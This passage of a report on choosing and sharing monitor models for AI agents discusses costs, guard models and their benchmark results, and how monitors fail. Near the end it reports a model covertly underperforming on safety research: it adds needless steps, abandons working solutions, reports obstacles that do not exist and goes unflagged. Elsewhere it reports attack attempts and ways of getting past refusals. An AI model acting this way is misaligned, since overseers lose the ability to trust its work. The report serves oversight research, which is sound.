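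Few closed models on sale are weak enough to trust by default. Even OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.4 model, Nano, scored 146.2 in Epoch AI's 2026 edition, against 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Providers still sell some older models but eventually retire them. A developer that rents its monitor will therefore usually trust it for only one task, based on its test results. The developer cannot inspect the weights or fine-tune the model freely to look for signs of sandbagging.

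The terms of service can also restrict what the developer does with the monitor's output. The large closed laboratories generally forbid customers to use their models to develop competing ones. Having the monitor read transcripts and send some to an employee should not break this rule. A developer who trains its own models is more likely to break it by using the rented monitor's scores to reward or penalise its agent, or by training a cheaper monitor to imitate them. Training a model to imitate a more capable one's outputs is a form of distillation. Chinese developers are often accused of distilling Western models, according to The Decoder, so laboratories have reason to watch for it. A small developer planning either use of the scores should get written permission or use a model whose licence allows it.

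Providers also limit where they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, do not offer their models in mainland China, so developers there have to use domestic or open-weight models. A company with staff in several countries should check that the monitor is available wherever its agents run. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and some customers or public bodies may refuse to have them in their systems. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions that OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind also publish open-weight models.

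Transcripts are also sensitive. The transcript of an agent that fixes bugs may include a company's source code, passwords left in configuration files and customer records. Using a rented monitor means sending this material to another company. If the agent already runs on the same provider's models, the monitor adds little exposure because that provider has already received most of the material. A monitor from a different laboratory reduces the risk of shared flaws but gives a second company a copy. Some providers offer not to keep the data, but the customer has to trust that they don't.

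A developer that runs the monitoring model on its own machines sends no data back to the model's maker, and AISI counts this among the main benefits of open weights. A developer that fine-tunes an open-weight agent on private data may have chosen open weights for confidentiality, and would lose much of that benefit by sending every transcript to a closed provider.

### Refusals and the Hugging Face investigation

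Closed providers train their models to decline dangerous requests and add filters that block suspicious material. A monitor has to read such material when an agent misbehaves. If an agent has written an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), the transcript contains it, and a filter may not be able to distinguish a customer who wants to use the exploit from one who wants to understand it.

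Hugging Face ran into this problem after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. According to CBS News, the company tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to reverse-engineer the attack, but the models' guardrails misclassified the work as an attempted attack and blocked it. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies GLM-5.2 as one of them.

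Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues from this case that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic whom The Next Web also quotes, says this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders and can use the same open models. They disagree about whether companies should publish dangerous capabilities at all. For a small developer choosing a monitor, the narrower lesson is that a closed model that works well on routine transcripts may refuse during a real attack.

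Hugging Face was investigating after the fact and had people who could switch tools, but an automated monitor's refusal may go unnoticed. If the software records a missing answer as a score of zero, the most dangerous runs could be ranked last. The example company should count a refusal as a flag and send the run to its employee. This works only if the filter rarely blocks innocent runs. If it blocked half a percent of them, about 50 of the 100 runs the employee can review each month would be false alarms from the filter.

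Laboratories may offer approved customers fewer restrictions. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI has limited GPT-6 Cyber, its most capable security model, to vetted security customers. A start-up outside the security business may not qualify, and it should find out whether it does before an incident. It can test for refusals by including transcripts with realistic exploit code among its planted runs.

Open-weight models also refuse requests, but less often, and developers have more ways around it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, mostly in reverse engineering, and AISI got past this by repeating the request a few times. A developer can do the same with a monitor. Another option is to download an "abliterated" copy, which someone has altered so that it stops refusing. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under that search term. These copies usually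 come from unknown uploaders and may contain hidden changes, so a developer who needs one would do better to make its own from the original model and test the result.

A model can also be poor at reading security material because its maker deliberately restricted its training. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. Metro Libre reports that the released version solves 81% of the problems on one hard exploit-writing benchmark, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The loss is moderate, and recognising an attack is a different skill from writing one. Still, a developer whose agents handle security work should compare monitors on attack transcripts rather than rely on general rankings.

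### When a supplier withdraws

A monitor's threshold is set for one particular model, so if the supplier withdraws that model, the developer has to find a new one and set the threshold again. In August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. It proposed 12 November as the date, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks. The reason was the change of ownership, not a failure to pay or a technical fault, and a small start-up can also be bought by a company that its supplier regards as a rival.

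A developer who has prepared can replace its monitor in eleven weeks. If the example company has kept 600 innocent runs for setting a 1% threshold, running a new monitor on them costs $240 at $2 per million tokens, and running it on the planted bad runs costs less. It is harder to have a second candidate that the company has already checked for trustworthiness.

Other withdrawals have come with less warning. Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* reports that the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models over security concerns about a month before Kimi K3's launch. Fable 5 was on price lists again by November, but in the meantime a company using it as its only monitor would have had to stop its agents or run them unmonitored.

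Companies can also delay or withhold open weights. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments, Axios reported in August. By late October, Artificial Analysis counted it among the models with published weights. Meta, long the main American publisher of large open-weight models, released its flagship Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Smaller developers who wait for the next open release may therefore not get it.

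Once a developer has downloaded a model, however, the maker cannot take back or change that copy. AISI describes this as a danger, since nobody can recall a harmful model, but it also makes open weights dependable for users. A small company that rents its monitor could keep a downloaded model as a backup, with a threshold already set, even if the backup catches fewer bad runs.

### The developer's own older or smaller models

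A developer that trains its own models can use one of them as the monitor, and nobody else can withdraw it. The developer knows what data went into each version, who had access to the weights and how the model behaved in use, so poisoned weights are less of a worry. It also pays no licence fees and doesn't have to send transcripts elsewhere.

Such a developer can accumulate several candidates, as Z.ai has. In Epoch AI's 2026 edition, GLM-4.6 scored 141.4, and its successors over roughly the next six months scored 144.6, 146.6 and 149.9. To monitor agents built on GLM-5.1, the last of these, Z.ai could try GLM-4.6, which scored about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

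Most smaller developers have fewer models to choose from, and their older ones are often too weak. Suppose a university group has trained an agent with a two-hour horizon. If the agent's horizon can be at most 8 times the monitor's, the group needs a monitor with a horizon of at least 15 minutes. If its previous model could manage only five-minute tasks, the ratio would be 24. The group could train a model with a horizon between those two, but that would probably cost more than downloading one of the older open-weight models.

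An older version may also be less independent of the newer one than its name suggests. Z.ai stated that it got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 only by scaling up post-training, the stage that follows a model's basic training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. If the earlier release monitored the later one, the two would share a base model, which is when subliminal learning is most likely. The developer should look for a version from before the last change of base model, and so should outsiders who download both their agent and their monitor from one maker.

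Developers who fine-tune an open-weight model know only the last part of its training history. Their earlier fine-tuned versions share a base model with the agent and may be almost as capable, so they are not independent of it and may not be weak enough to trust. These versions are still useful for comparison. If a new agent gets much higher suspicion scores than an earlier version did on the same tasks, the developer has a reason to investigate.

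### What monitoring costs the example company

If the monitor reads each of the example company's runs once, the month's 2 billion tokens cost $4,000 at $2 per million input tokens.

Checking a run while it is in progress costs more if the monitor starts from the beginning every time. After the first step it reads 2,000 tokens, after the second 4,000, and after the hundredth 200,000. For a run of n steps with s tokens each,

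total tokens = s × n × (n + 1) / 2

With n = 100 and s = 2,000, the total is 10.1 million tokens a run, or 50.5 times the length of the transcript. The company would pay about $202,000 a month. These figures leave out the tokens that the monitor writes and caching, which lowers the price of repeated text.

Two dollars was a common price in November 2026. The table uses list prices from IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking of models on a Chinese technology news site. The prices for GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro come from the ranking published two weeks earlier.

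| Model | Weights | Price per million input tokens | Each run read once | Whole record reread at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | $0.15 | $300 | $15,150 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | open | $0.43 | $860 | $43,430 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | $1.40 | $2,800 | $141,400 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | open | $2 | $4,000 | $202,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Carbon | closed | $2 | $4,000 | $202,000 |
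| Claude Opus 5.5 | closed | $4 | $8,000 | $404,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra | closed | $8 | $16,000 | $808,000 |

Prices do not follow ability closely. Claude Opus 4.6 still cost $5 per million tokens in November, more than its stronger successor Opus 5.5. Developers who rent an old closed model because they trust it may therefore pay more than they would for a newer one. An old open-weight model costs whatever the cheapest reliable host charges.

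Caching makes rereading much cheaper. GLM-5.2's list price per million tokens was $1.40 for new input and $0.26 for input that the provider had cached. In the best case, each token is billed at the full price once and at the cached price every time after that. A run then costs $0.28 for 200,000 new tokens and about $2.57 for 9.9 million repeated ones, which brings the monthly bill to roughly $28,500, compared with $141,400 without caching. Caching is also the most likely reason that AISI's cyber runs of 100 million tokens cost about $85 each with Claude Opus 4.6, when the input alone would have cost up to $500 at $5 per million tokens.

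Output adds little to the cost if the monitor is brief. A verdict of 500 tokens per run comes to 5 million tokens a month, or $50 at the $2 models' output price of $10 per million. A verdict at every step raises that to 500 million tokens and $5,000. A monitor that reasons at length before each verdict could easily write ten times as much, at a cost of $50,000.

If the monitor reads only the new steps at each check, the input bill stays at $4,000. Rereading the whole record every 10 steps would cost $22,000 without caching. If a tenth of runs got middling scores and the monitor then read those in full, this would add $400.

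At these prices, having a model read every run once probably costs less than paying the employee who reviews the flagged ones. The company could afford two monitors from unrelated model families, such as a trusted older model and a stronger rented one, and send the employee the runs that either ranks highest. But the review queue would still hold only 100 runs, so about half would come from each monitor.

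### Which route suits which developer

Many developers will combine these routes, using a downloaded model for constant monitoring and a rented one for difficult cases. Any of them could also try downloading a purpose-built guard model.

| Developer | Downloaded open-weight model | Rented closed model | Own older or smaller model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains its own models | A good choice if the developer's older models are too weak, and independent of the agent | Useful for a second opinion, but the terms may rule out using its scores in training | The best-known history, provided the model is strong enough and has a different base from the agent |
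| Fine-tunes an open-weight model | Usually the best choice, from a different family than the agent, on machines the developer already has | Strong, but sends private transcripts to another company and may refuse security material | Earlier versions share the agent's base and are seldom much weaker |
| Rents a frontier agent | The most practical trusted monitor, but the gap to the agent may be too large for it to catch enough | The most capable monitor, though rarely a trusted one, with little new exposure if the agent's provider also supplies it | Usually none |

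## Sharing one open-weight monitor among many projects

A guard model is a model, usually small, trained to label text or agent actions as safe or unsafe. Several research groups publish publicly downloadable guard models for agents. Twenty small companies could use the same one and divide the work of testing it, but its mistakes would then affect all of them.

### What projects can share

Projects that run the same unmodified weights have the same monitor, so a test by one project is evidence for the others.

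Developers can also share training data and each train their own monitor on it. This costs more, but it lets each one choose a base model unrelated to its agent and so avoid the risk of subliminal learning.

Trust tests are harder to write than to reuse. One team can prepare convincing harmful transcripts, and the others can adapt them to their own tools. If the teams publish the transcripts, however, later models may be trained on them, and a good score will then be weaker evidence that a model can be trusted.

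The written policy, which tells the monitor what to flag, is easy to copy. Adding one instruction greatly improved the monitors in Xu's experiments, so a good policy may help as much as a better model. Twenty companies with bug-fixing agents could use the same general policy, and each could add a list of the files and services its agents may use.

### How a guard model for agents works

*AgentDoG* (2026) describes a family of guard models with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The laboratory fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models and released the guards and their data. Most earlier guards judge the last message in a conversation, but AgentDoG reads the whole transcript and labels it unsafe if any step was unsafe, even when the final answer looks harmless.

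A second version of each guard also labels an unsafe run with one of 8 sources of risk, one of 14 ways the agent failed and one of 10 kinds of harm. For example, the source might be instructions hidden in a web page, the failure might be acting without the user's consent, and the harm might be a leak of private information.

Real unsafe runs are too rare to train on, so the laboratory generated more than 100,000 artificial ones. For each transcript, its software picked a source, a failure and a harm, and decided whether the agent would notice the danger. A model then planned a task that fit these choices and drew on some of about 10,000 available tools. Other models wrote the user's request, the agent's actions and the tools' responses, with the danger appearing at the planned step. Automatic checks discarded about half of the transcripts. The laboratory trained the guards to predict the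 correct label for each remaining transcript.

A developer gives AgentDoG a definition of the task and a transcript, and the model outputs "safe" or "unsafe". The label alone is no use for ranking runs, but a developer who hosts the model can score each run by the probability the model assigns to the word "unsafe".

The laboratory also used AgentDoG to find the steps that led to an agent's action. The guard calculates how likely the action was given the transcript up to each point:

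gain from step i = log P(action | steps 1 to i) − log P(action | steps 1 to i − 1)

A step with a large gain probably influenced the action. In one example, a user asked an agent to send money to Zhang Wei, and the agent found three contacts with that name. It assumed the user meant a co-worker and sent the money. AgentDoG ranked this assumption among the three most important steps, while the model it was built from picked the later message confirming the payment. This method could show the example company's employee where to look in a flagged run. But the evidence is a few case studies, and the method is slow on long transcripts because the model must process the text repeatedly.

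In the laboratory's own tests, the 4-billion-parameter AgentDoG caught 95.6% of the unsafe runs in ATBench, a set of 500 transcripts, half of them unsafe. Its published precision implies that it also flagged 10% of the safe runs. Llama Guard 3, which Meta built for conversations, caught 6.8% of the unsafe runs. ATBench uses tools that do not appear in AgentDoG's training data, but its transcripts were generated by the same process as that data, which probably favours AgentDoG. The transcripts also average nine turns, whereas the example company's runs have 100 steps.

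### How guards do on other tests

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how well guards built for conversations, guards built for agents and general models could judge whole runs and single actions. Their own guard, StepGuard, also comes partly from the Shanghai laboratory, so the comparison is not independent.

| Model | Built for | Parameters | Accuracy on whole runs | Accuracy on single actions |
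|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | conversations | 8 billion | 46.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3-Guard | conversations | 8 billion | 54.7% | 75.6% |
| ProGuard | conversations | 7 billion | 58.3% | 75.4% |
| Safiron | agents | 8 billion | 56.4% | 65.3% |
| TS-Guard | agents | 7 billion | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| AgentDoG | agents | 4 billion | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| ShieldAgent | agents | 7 billion | 76.4% | 60.8% |
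| StepGuard (developers' own figures) | agents | 4 billion | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | general use | 4 billion | 70.5% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | general use | undisclosed | 83.0% | 81.3% |

The conversation guards did poorly on whole runs. Their results on single actions look better than they are, because most of the actions in one of the two tests were safe. Qwen3-Guard caught none of the unsafe actions in that test.

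AgentDoG was worse at judging single actions than the general Qwen model it was built from. In a separate analysis, it flagged 98.8% of the unsafe examples but also 73.5% of the safe ones. A project that wants to pause agents mid-run should therefore test a guard on unfinished runs, even if the guard does well on complete ones. AgentDoG's accuracy on ATBench was also only 61.9%, whereas *AgentDoG* reported 92.8%. Much of that difference probably comes from a harder version of the test, since GPT-5.4 scored 65.9% in the newer evaluation and the older GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% in *AgentDoG*.

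To train StepGuard, Zheng and colleagues generated runs that shared a history and then split into a safe and an unsafe action. They added harmless uses of the same tools so that the guard would not learn to treat the tools themselves as suspicious. During further training, they gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately. When StepGuard checked an agent's actions before they took effect, successful prompt injections fell by 77.3% on average across two tests, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. On a third test, with openly harmful requests, the share of harmless tasks the agent completed fell from 70.9% to 52.8%.

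In *BraveGuard*, Feng, Du and colleagues (2026) trained guards on transcripts of OpenClaw, an agent that operates a computer. They collected attack methods from 110 papers, turned these into 7,308 tasks and had OpenClaw attempt them. A model then labelled the transcripts. After each round of training, they used the guards' mistakes on held-out runs to decide which tasks to add.

The developers report that existing guards averaged 38.79% accuracy on a test called AgentHazard, while guards trained this way averaged 82.38%. The lower average combines conversation guards, which scored 26% to 33%, with two versions of AgentDoG, which scored 64% and 65%. The published percentages imply that the test contained 195 unsafe runs and 68 safe ones, so a guard that flagged every run as unsafe would have scored 74%.

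Training on agent transcripts still helped, raising one guard's catch rate from 1% to 61% when the list of risks was fixed, and to 91% with the full method. But the guard trained with the full method also flagged 26 of the 68 safe runs. The table uses the earlier bell-curve model to estimate what such results would mean at the 1% false-alarm rate the example company can handle.

| Guard and test | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Estimated catch rate at 1% |
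|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG 4B on ATBench (own figures) | 95.6% | 10% | 75% |
| AgentDoG 4B in the StepGuard comparison | 98.8% | 73.5% | 24% |
| StepGuard in the same paper (own figures) | 86.4% | 21.6% | 33% |
| AgentDoG 7B on AgentHazard | 60.5% | 22% | 10% |
| BraveGuard 8B on AgentHazard (own figures) | 91.3% | 38% | 25% |

These are rough estimates, especially for AgentHazard, which has only 68 safe runs, and the StepGuard figures include judgements of single actions. Even so, outside the test that resembles AgentDoG's training data, a guard might find only one to three of the company's 10 monthly bad runs. Published catch rates can also be misleading. In the second and third rows, AgentDoG catches more than StepGuard only because it flags nearly everything.

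### What guards still miss

Stronger models also miss a lot. In *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), closed general models approved or blocked an agent's actions on a computer. The requests were harmless, but the agent could easily do damage while carrying them out. In one task, the user asked the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the careless way to do so would also delete other browsing history.

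The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, correctly judged 79.9% of 324 human-labelled actions, but only half of the 58 that came from tasks with such traps. In a live test of 45 tasks, the agent caused damage in 17 without a guard and 15 with one. The guard corrected one harmful run and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that would have ended well.

The same study shows that a published score can transfer poorly to another benchmark. DeAction, a guard method from another group, reached 84% accuracy on its creators' benchmark but 58% on OSGuard, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the underlying model in both cases.

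*PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 16 general models could stop an agent at the right moment in 1,139 transcripts that each lead to harm. To succeed, a model had to step in after the first warning sign but before the harm became irreversible, and name the right kind of risk. GPT-4o did best, succeeding in 40.74% of cases. On average, the models stopped the agent before any warning sign in 47% of cases and too late in fewer than 1%.

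The smaller models seemed to react to alarming words. When Sun and colleagues replaced words like "knife" and "transfer" with neutral ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro went from stopping too early to stopping at the right time in 115 transcripts. The three open-weight models in this comparison did so in only 25 to 27. Many of the models came out in 2024 and 2025, as did the candidates for a trusted monitor. A monitor that reacts to alarming words would do badly on the example company's transcripts, because ordinary code is full of words like "kill", "attack" and "password".

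Guards can also miss harm that comes from something the agent failed to do. An agent might use a secret key properly but leave a copy where others can read it. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on 120 transcripts with such omissions and 120 without. Three existing guards, including a newer version of AgentDoG, found at most 5.6% of the missing steps. Claude Opus 4.8 found 49%, and a guard trained for the purpose found 58%. The existing guards had learned to label what they saw, so finding missing steps was new to them. But such omissions are common in coding. Among GLM-5.3's runs that produced working code, 57% left out a necessary safety step, while 30% contained a forbidden action.

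Most of these tests measure carelessness, harmful requests or injected instructions, not deliberate concealment by a capable agent. In AgentDoG's artificial runs, for example, the unsafe agent fails to notice a danger and carries on, so the runs include few examples of an agent that knowingly misbehaves and tries to hide it. A good guard score is therefore only indirect evidence of protection against scheming. METR's experiment with hidden side tasks is closer to the situation in which developers would use a trusted monitor.

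### Existing shared efforts

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The developer supplies a written policy along with the text to judge, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. Changing the policy requires no training, so it is easy to combine a common policy with local rules. OpenAI worked on the release with ROOST, a non-profit that develops open safety tools, and ROOST started a community for users of open safety models to exchange experience. The model's main purpose is to moderate online content, so a developer would have to test it on agent transcripts. OpenAI warned that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can do better on complex risks.

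Meta's LlamaFirewall, also from 2025, is closer to what a developer of agents needs. It combines a small detector for prompt injection, a scanner for insecure code and a monitor called AlignmentCheck. AlignmentCheck has a general model read the agent's reasoning and judge whether its actions still serve the user's goal. Meta reported that the injection detector and AlignmentCheck together cut the attack success rate in one test from 17.6% to 1.75%. Meta used Llama 4 Maverick, which is near the half-hour trust limit, as one of the models for AlignmentCheck. Customers who rent a frontier agent can give AlignmentCheck only a summary of the agent's reasoning, so it will probably work less well for them.

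SingGuard-NSFA is a newer set of four open guards with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* reports that all four had F1 scores above 94% in the developers' own tests. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct. A team can add a risk category by training a small classifier on the guard's internal activity, without changing the guard. When the developers attached such classifiers to Llama Guard 3, its F1 on one test rose by 17.6 points.

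Help Net Security calls Llama Guard 3 the most widely downloaded content-safety model, so in late 2026 it may be the closest thing to a shared monitor. But it is a poor choice for monitoring agents, so popularity is evidently a poor guide to whether a guard suits this job. It missed most unsafe runs in ATBench, and it caught under 4% of those in AgentHazard's main comparison and found none of the missing safety steps.

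### The case for and against sharing

Sharing a monitor saves the most on work that does not grow with the number of users. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months. If 20 projects each reviewed a different monitor that thoroughly, the reviews would take about 80 person-months. If they shared a monitor and split one review evenly, each project would contribute about four working days. Sharing does not reduce the cost of reading transcripts, since each project still has its own 2 billion tokens a month to monitor.

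A public model also gets more scrutiny. Feng, Zhang and colleagues, who are at Tsinghua University rather than the Shanghai laboratory, were able to download the newer AgentDoG, run it on their own test and show that it overlooks missing safety steps. As with any downloaded model, each project can also keep its transcripts on its own machines.

The main practical objection is that a shared monitor may not suit every project's transcripts. Feng and colleagues warn that BraveGuard may perform differently on agents whose transcripts have another format, although one version reached 86.4% accuracy on ATBench, whose format was not in its training data. Long transcripts can also be a problem. The guard for missing safety steps had a limit of 32,768 tokens in training and testing, so the example company would have to cut each transcript into at least seven pieces. The guard might then fail to detect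 that a key copied in the first piece was not deleted in the last.

It is often unclear who will maintain a free model. A research group may publish a guard, answer questions for a few months and then move on to the next version. In 2026, the Shanghai laboratory released AgentDoG and AgentDoG 1.5 and contributed to StepGuard. A company that depends on such a guard has no contract obliging anyone to fix faults or announce updates.

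Shared blind spots are harder to detect. StepGuard, SingGuard, the guard for missing safety steps and most versions of AgentDoG and BraveGuard are built on Qwen models. A developer whose agent is also a fine-tuned Qwen model should prefer one of the Llama versions. Guards built on different bases may still have learned from the same model, because their makers use a few leading models to write and label training data. Anyone can also study a public monitor in advance.

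### One mistake in twenty projects

Suppose 20 projects each have a monitor that misses 20% of bad runs, and the same kind of bad run occurs once in every project. The expected number of misses is 20 × 0.2 = 4 whether or not the projects share a monitor, but sharing one greatly changes the distribution of misses.

If all 20 projects use the same monitor in the same way, either all of them catch this kind of run or all of them miss it, and the probability that they all miss it is 0.2. If each project has a different monitor and their errors are independent, that probability falls to 0.2 to the 20th power, or about 1 in 100 trillion. At least one project will then almost certainly catch the run and can warn the others. Without such a warning, the average project is no better off with separate monitors.

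Research suggests that different models' errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has four options, two models that pick wrong answers at random will agree a third of the time. Models with the same maker or architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when they shared neither.

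*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. Neither study measured how often agent monitors miss the same bad run, so the size of the effect in monitoring is unknown.

Even a moderate overlap in the monitors' errors removes much of the benefit of using different ones. Suppose 10% of bad runs fool every monitor, and each monitor independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each still misses 20% overall, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But the probability that all 20 miss the same run is slightly over 10%, about half the risk with one shared monitor. If their errors were fully independent, that risk would be close to zero.

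### Three ways to organise sharing

In the first arrangement, every project downloads the same weights and adapts the monitor locally. The safest changes are to the threshold and the written policy, because they leave the weights as others tested them. Adding a small classifier like SingGuard's also leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning the whole model may fit it better to local tools, but the project then has to repeat the trust tests and loses much of the saving from sharing. Local changes also make the projects' errors less alike, though the projects will still share any blind spot that comes from the weights.

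A hosted service would run one monitor for all 20 projects. The operator could employ specialists, correct a fault for every project at once and notice when the same attack appears in several of them. This would suit companies that rent their agents and have no graphics processors of their own. At the lowest price quoted earlier, $0.15 per million tokens, the projects' 40 billion monthly tokens would cost $6,000, or $300 per project, excluding the operator's staff costs. But every project would have to send its transcripts to the operator, so a break-in there could expose all 20 companies' source code, and an outage would leave every project unmonitored.

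The third possibility is a certified list. A public institute or non-profit would test several models and list the exact versions that passed, with their catch rates on different kinds of agents at a 1% false-alarm rate. Projects would then choose one and run it themselves. At four person-months per review, a list of four models would take 16 person-months, compared with 80 for separate reviews. Developers could choose a monitor unrelated to their agent, and transcripts would stay local. However, the certifier's tests could miss some weaknesses, and a model that passes on typical agents may fail on a project whose agent uses unusual tools.

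For most small developers, a certified list with local thresholds and policies looks like the best of these arrangements, because developers can share the expensive testing without all using the same model. The list's value depends on its monitors missing different runs, which the certifier can check directly. If two monitors each miss 20% of 200 planted runs and their errors are independent, both should miss about 8 runs. If both miss 30, the second monitor adds little protection, even if it comes from a different company.

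## How an ageing monitor loses its value

A monitor's parameters stay fixed while the work it checks changes. A monitor that caught most planted bad runs in January may miss many by December, after the developer has upgraded the agent, given it new tools and let it work for longer. The developer won't see this decline in ordinary use, because they rarely learn about the bad runs the monitor missed.

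### The agent pulls ahead

Suppose a monitor starts with the same time horizon as the agent and the developer always runs the newest agent. If time horizons double every d months, then after t months

horizon ratio = 2^(t/d)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

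| Age of the monitor | Ratio if horizons double every 4 months | Ratio if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
| 24 months | 64 | 10.8 |

At the faster pace, a monitor reaches the example limit of 8 after a year. METR's monitoring tests suggest that more bad runs will get past it as it approaches that limit, but they don't show how many more at each ratio.

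The pace is uncertain. METR considers measurements of horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest agents of 2026 are in that range. The two columns are therefore better for planning than for prediction. In practice, the ratio stays constant until the developer upgrades its agent, then jumps, so an upgrade is a better reason to retest the monitor than a calendar date.

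### Longer transcripts

Agents that can do longer tasks usually leave longer transcripts. If the example company's runs grew from 100 steps to 200, each transcript would reach 400,000 tokens and the monthly bill for reading them would double. An older monitor that accepts 128,000 tokens would have to read each transcript in four parts instead of two.

Length can also impair a monitor that is able to take in the whole text. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models on transcripts of an agent that had to work out from a user's emails what she owed her friends and then pay them. The monitor saw the agent's actions and their results, but not its reasoning, and rated each run's suspiciousness from 1 to 5. The researchers built pairs of transcripts that differed only in one violation. In one type, the agent paid an email address with a single letter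 changed. In another, it split a forbidden $9,500 transfer into payments of $3,100. They then measured

suspicion gap = average score of bad runs − average score of innocent runs

With an ordinary monitoring prompt, the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 narrowed as transcripts grew and almost vanished beyond 50,000 tokens. On transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, monitors could rate innocent runs as more suspicious than bad ones. If that happened with the example company's 200,000-token transcripts, sending the employee the 100 highest-scoring runs would work worse than sending 100 chosen at random.

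The long transcripts were partly artificial, because Yang and colleagues extended the originals, typically 20,000 to 30,000 tokens long, with unrelated email and file searches. For three of the four types of violation, this sharply changed the mix of tools in the transcripts, so the monitors may have reacted partly to the unusual mix rather than the length. But the split-payment transcripts kept nearly the same mix at every length, and Sonnet 4.5's gap collapsed on those too.

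Monitors did better when the work was split between two models. One read the transcript and listed the relevant facts in neutral terms, and the other scored the list without seeing the transcript. Sonnet 4.5's gap then stayed above 1.5 points for most violations, even beyond 50,000 tokens. All seven models got better at noticing when the agent broke an explicit restriction. The weakest, Claude Haiku 3.5, gained little on the harder violations, so the method cannot fully make up for a lack of ability. The researchers also wrote separate instructions for each type of violation, which told the first model what to look for. Xu's experiments showed that telling a monitor what to look for can by itself improve it a great deal.

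Neutral wording also prevented refusals. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge every split-payment transcript of up to 40,000 tokens and at least 80% of the longer ones. But a neutral list sometimes failed to show the second model why a series of small payments mattered.

The example company could combine this method with the interval checks described earlier. Ten steps come to 20,000 tokens, below the length where the trouble began. The monitor could add the important facts from each extract to a running list and judge the list at the end. The company would need to test this on its own planted runs, since finding a misdirected payment differs from finding sabotage in code.

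### New tools and new habits

A monitor's instructions also go out of date. If the company gives its bug-fixing agent a browser, the list of permitted services in those instructions is wrong from that day. Other changes affect the definition of a run. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents powered by GPT-6 Astra. An agent that never stops never produces a complete transcript for a monitor to read, so a company monitoring one would have to decide what counts as one run before it could calculate a false-alarm rate.

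Even with the same tools, a new agent may misbehave in ways its predecessor did not. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* describes AISI's simulated tests of whether agents would attack targets outside their assignment. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on the software supply chain (code that other programs depend on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so in a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes created fake identities and tried to get malicious code into open-source projects. A developer that had tested its monitor only on GPT-5.5's behaviour would have had no example of such an attack.

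Another new habit is much harder to detect. OpenAI's researchers, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, noticed that Astra added needless preliminary steps to safety research tasks, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. On matched coding tasks, Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the task was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as capabilities work. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown no such difference. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of the original sessions.

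OpenAI's Marcus Williams saw no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. Either way, a monitor would have trouble detecting the behavior, because an invented obstacle in a single transcript looks like an ordinary failure. The researchers measured the difference by comparing matched tasks.

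After each upgrade, a developer should therefore add planted runs based on what others have reported about the new agent. It should also keep some of the old runs, so that it can tell whether a change in the monitor's results is due only to the change in the test.

### Reasoning that is harder to read

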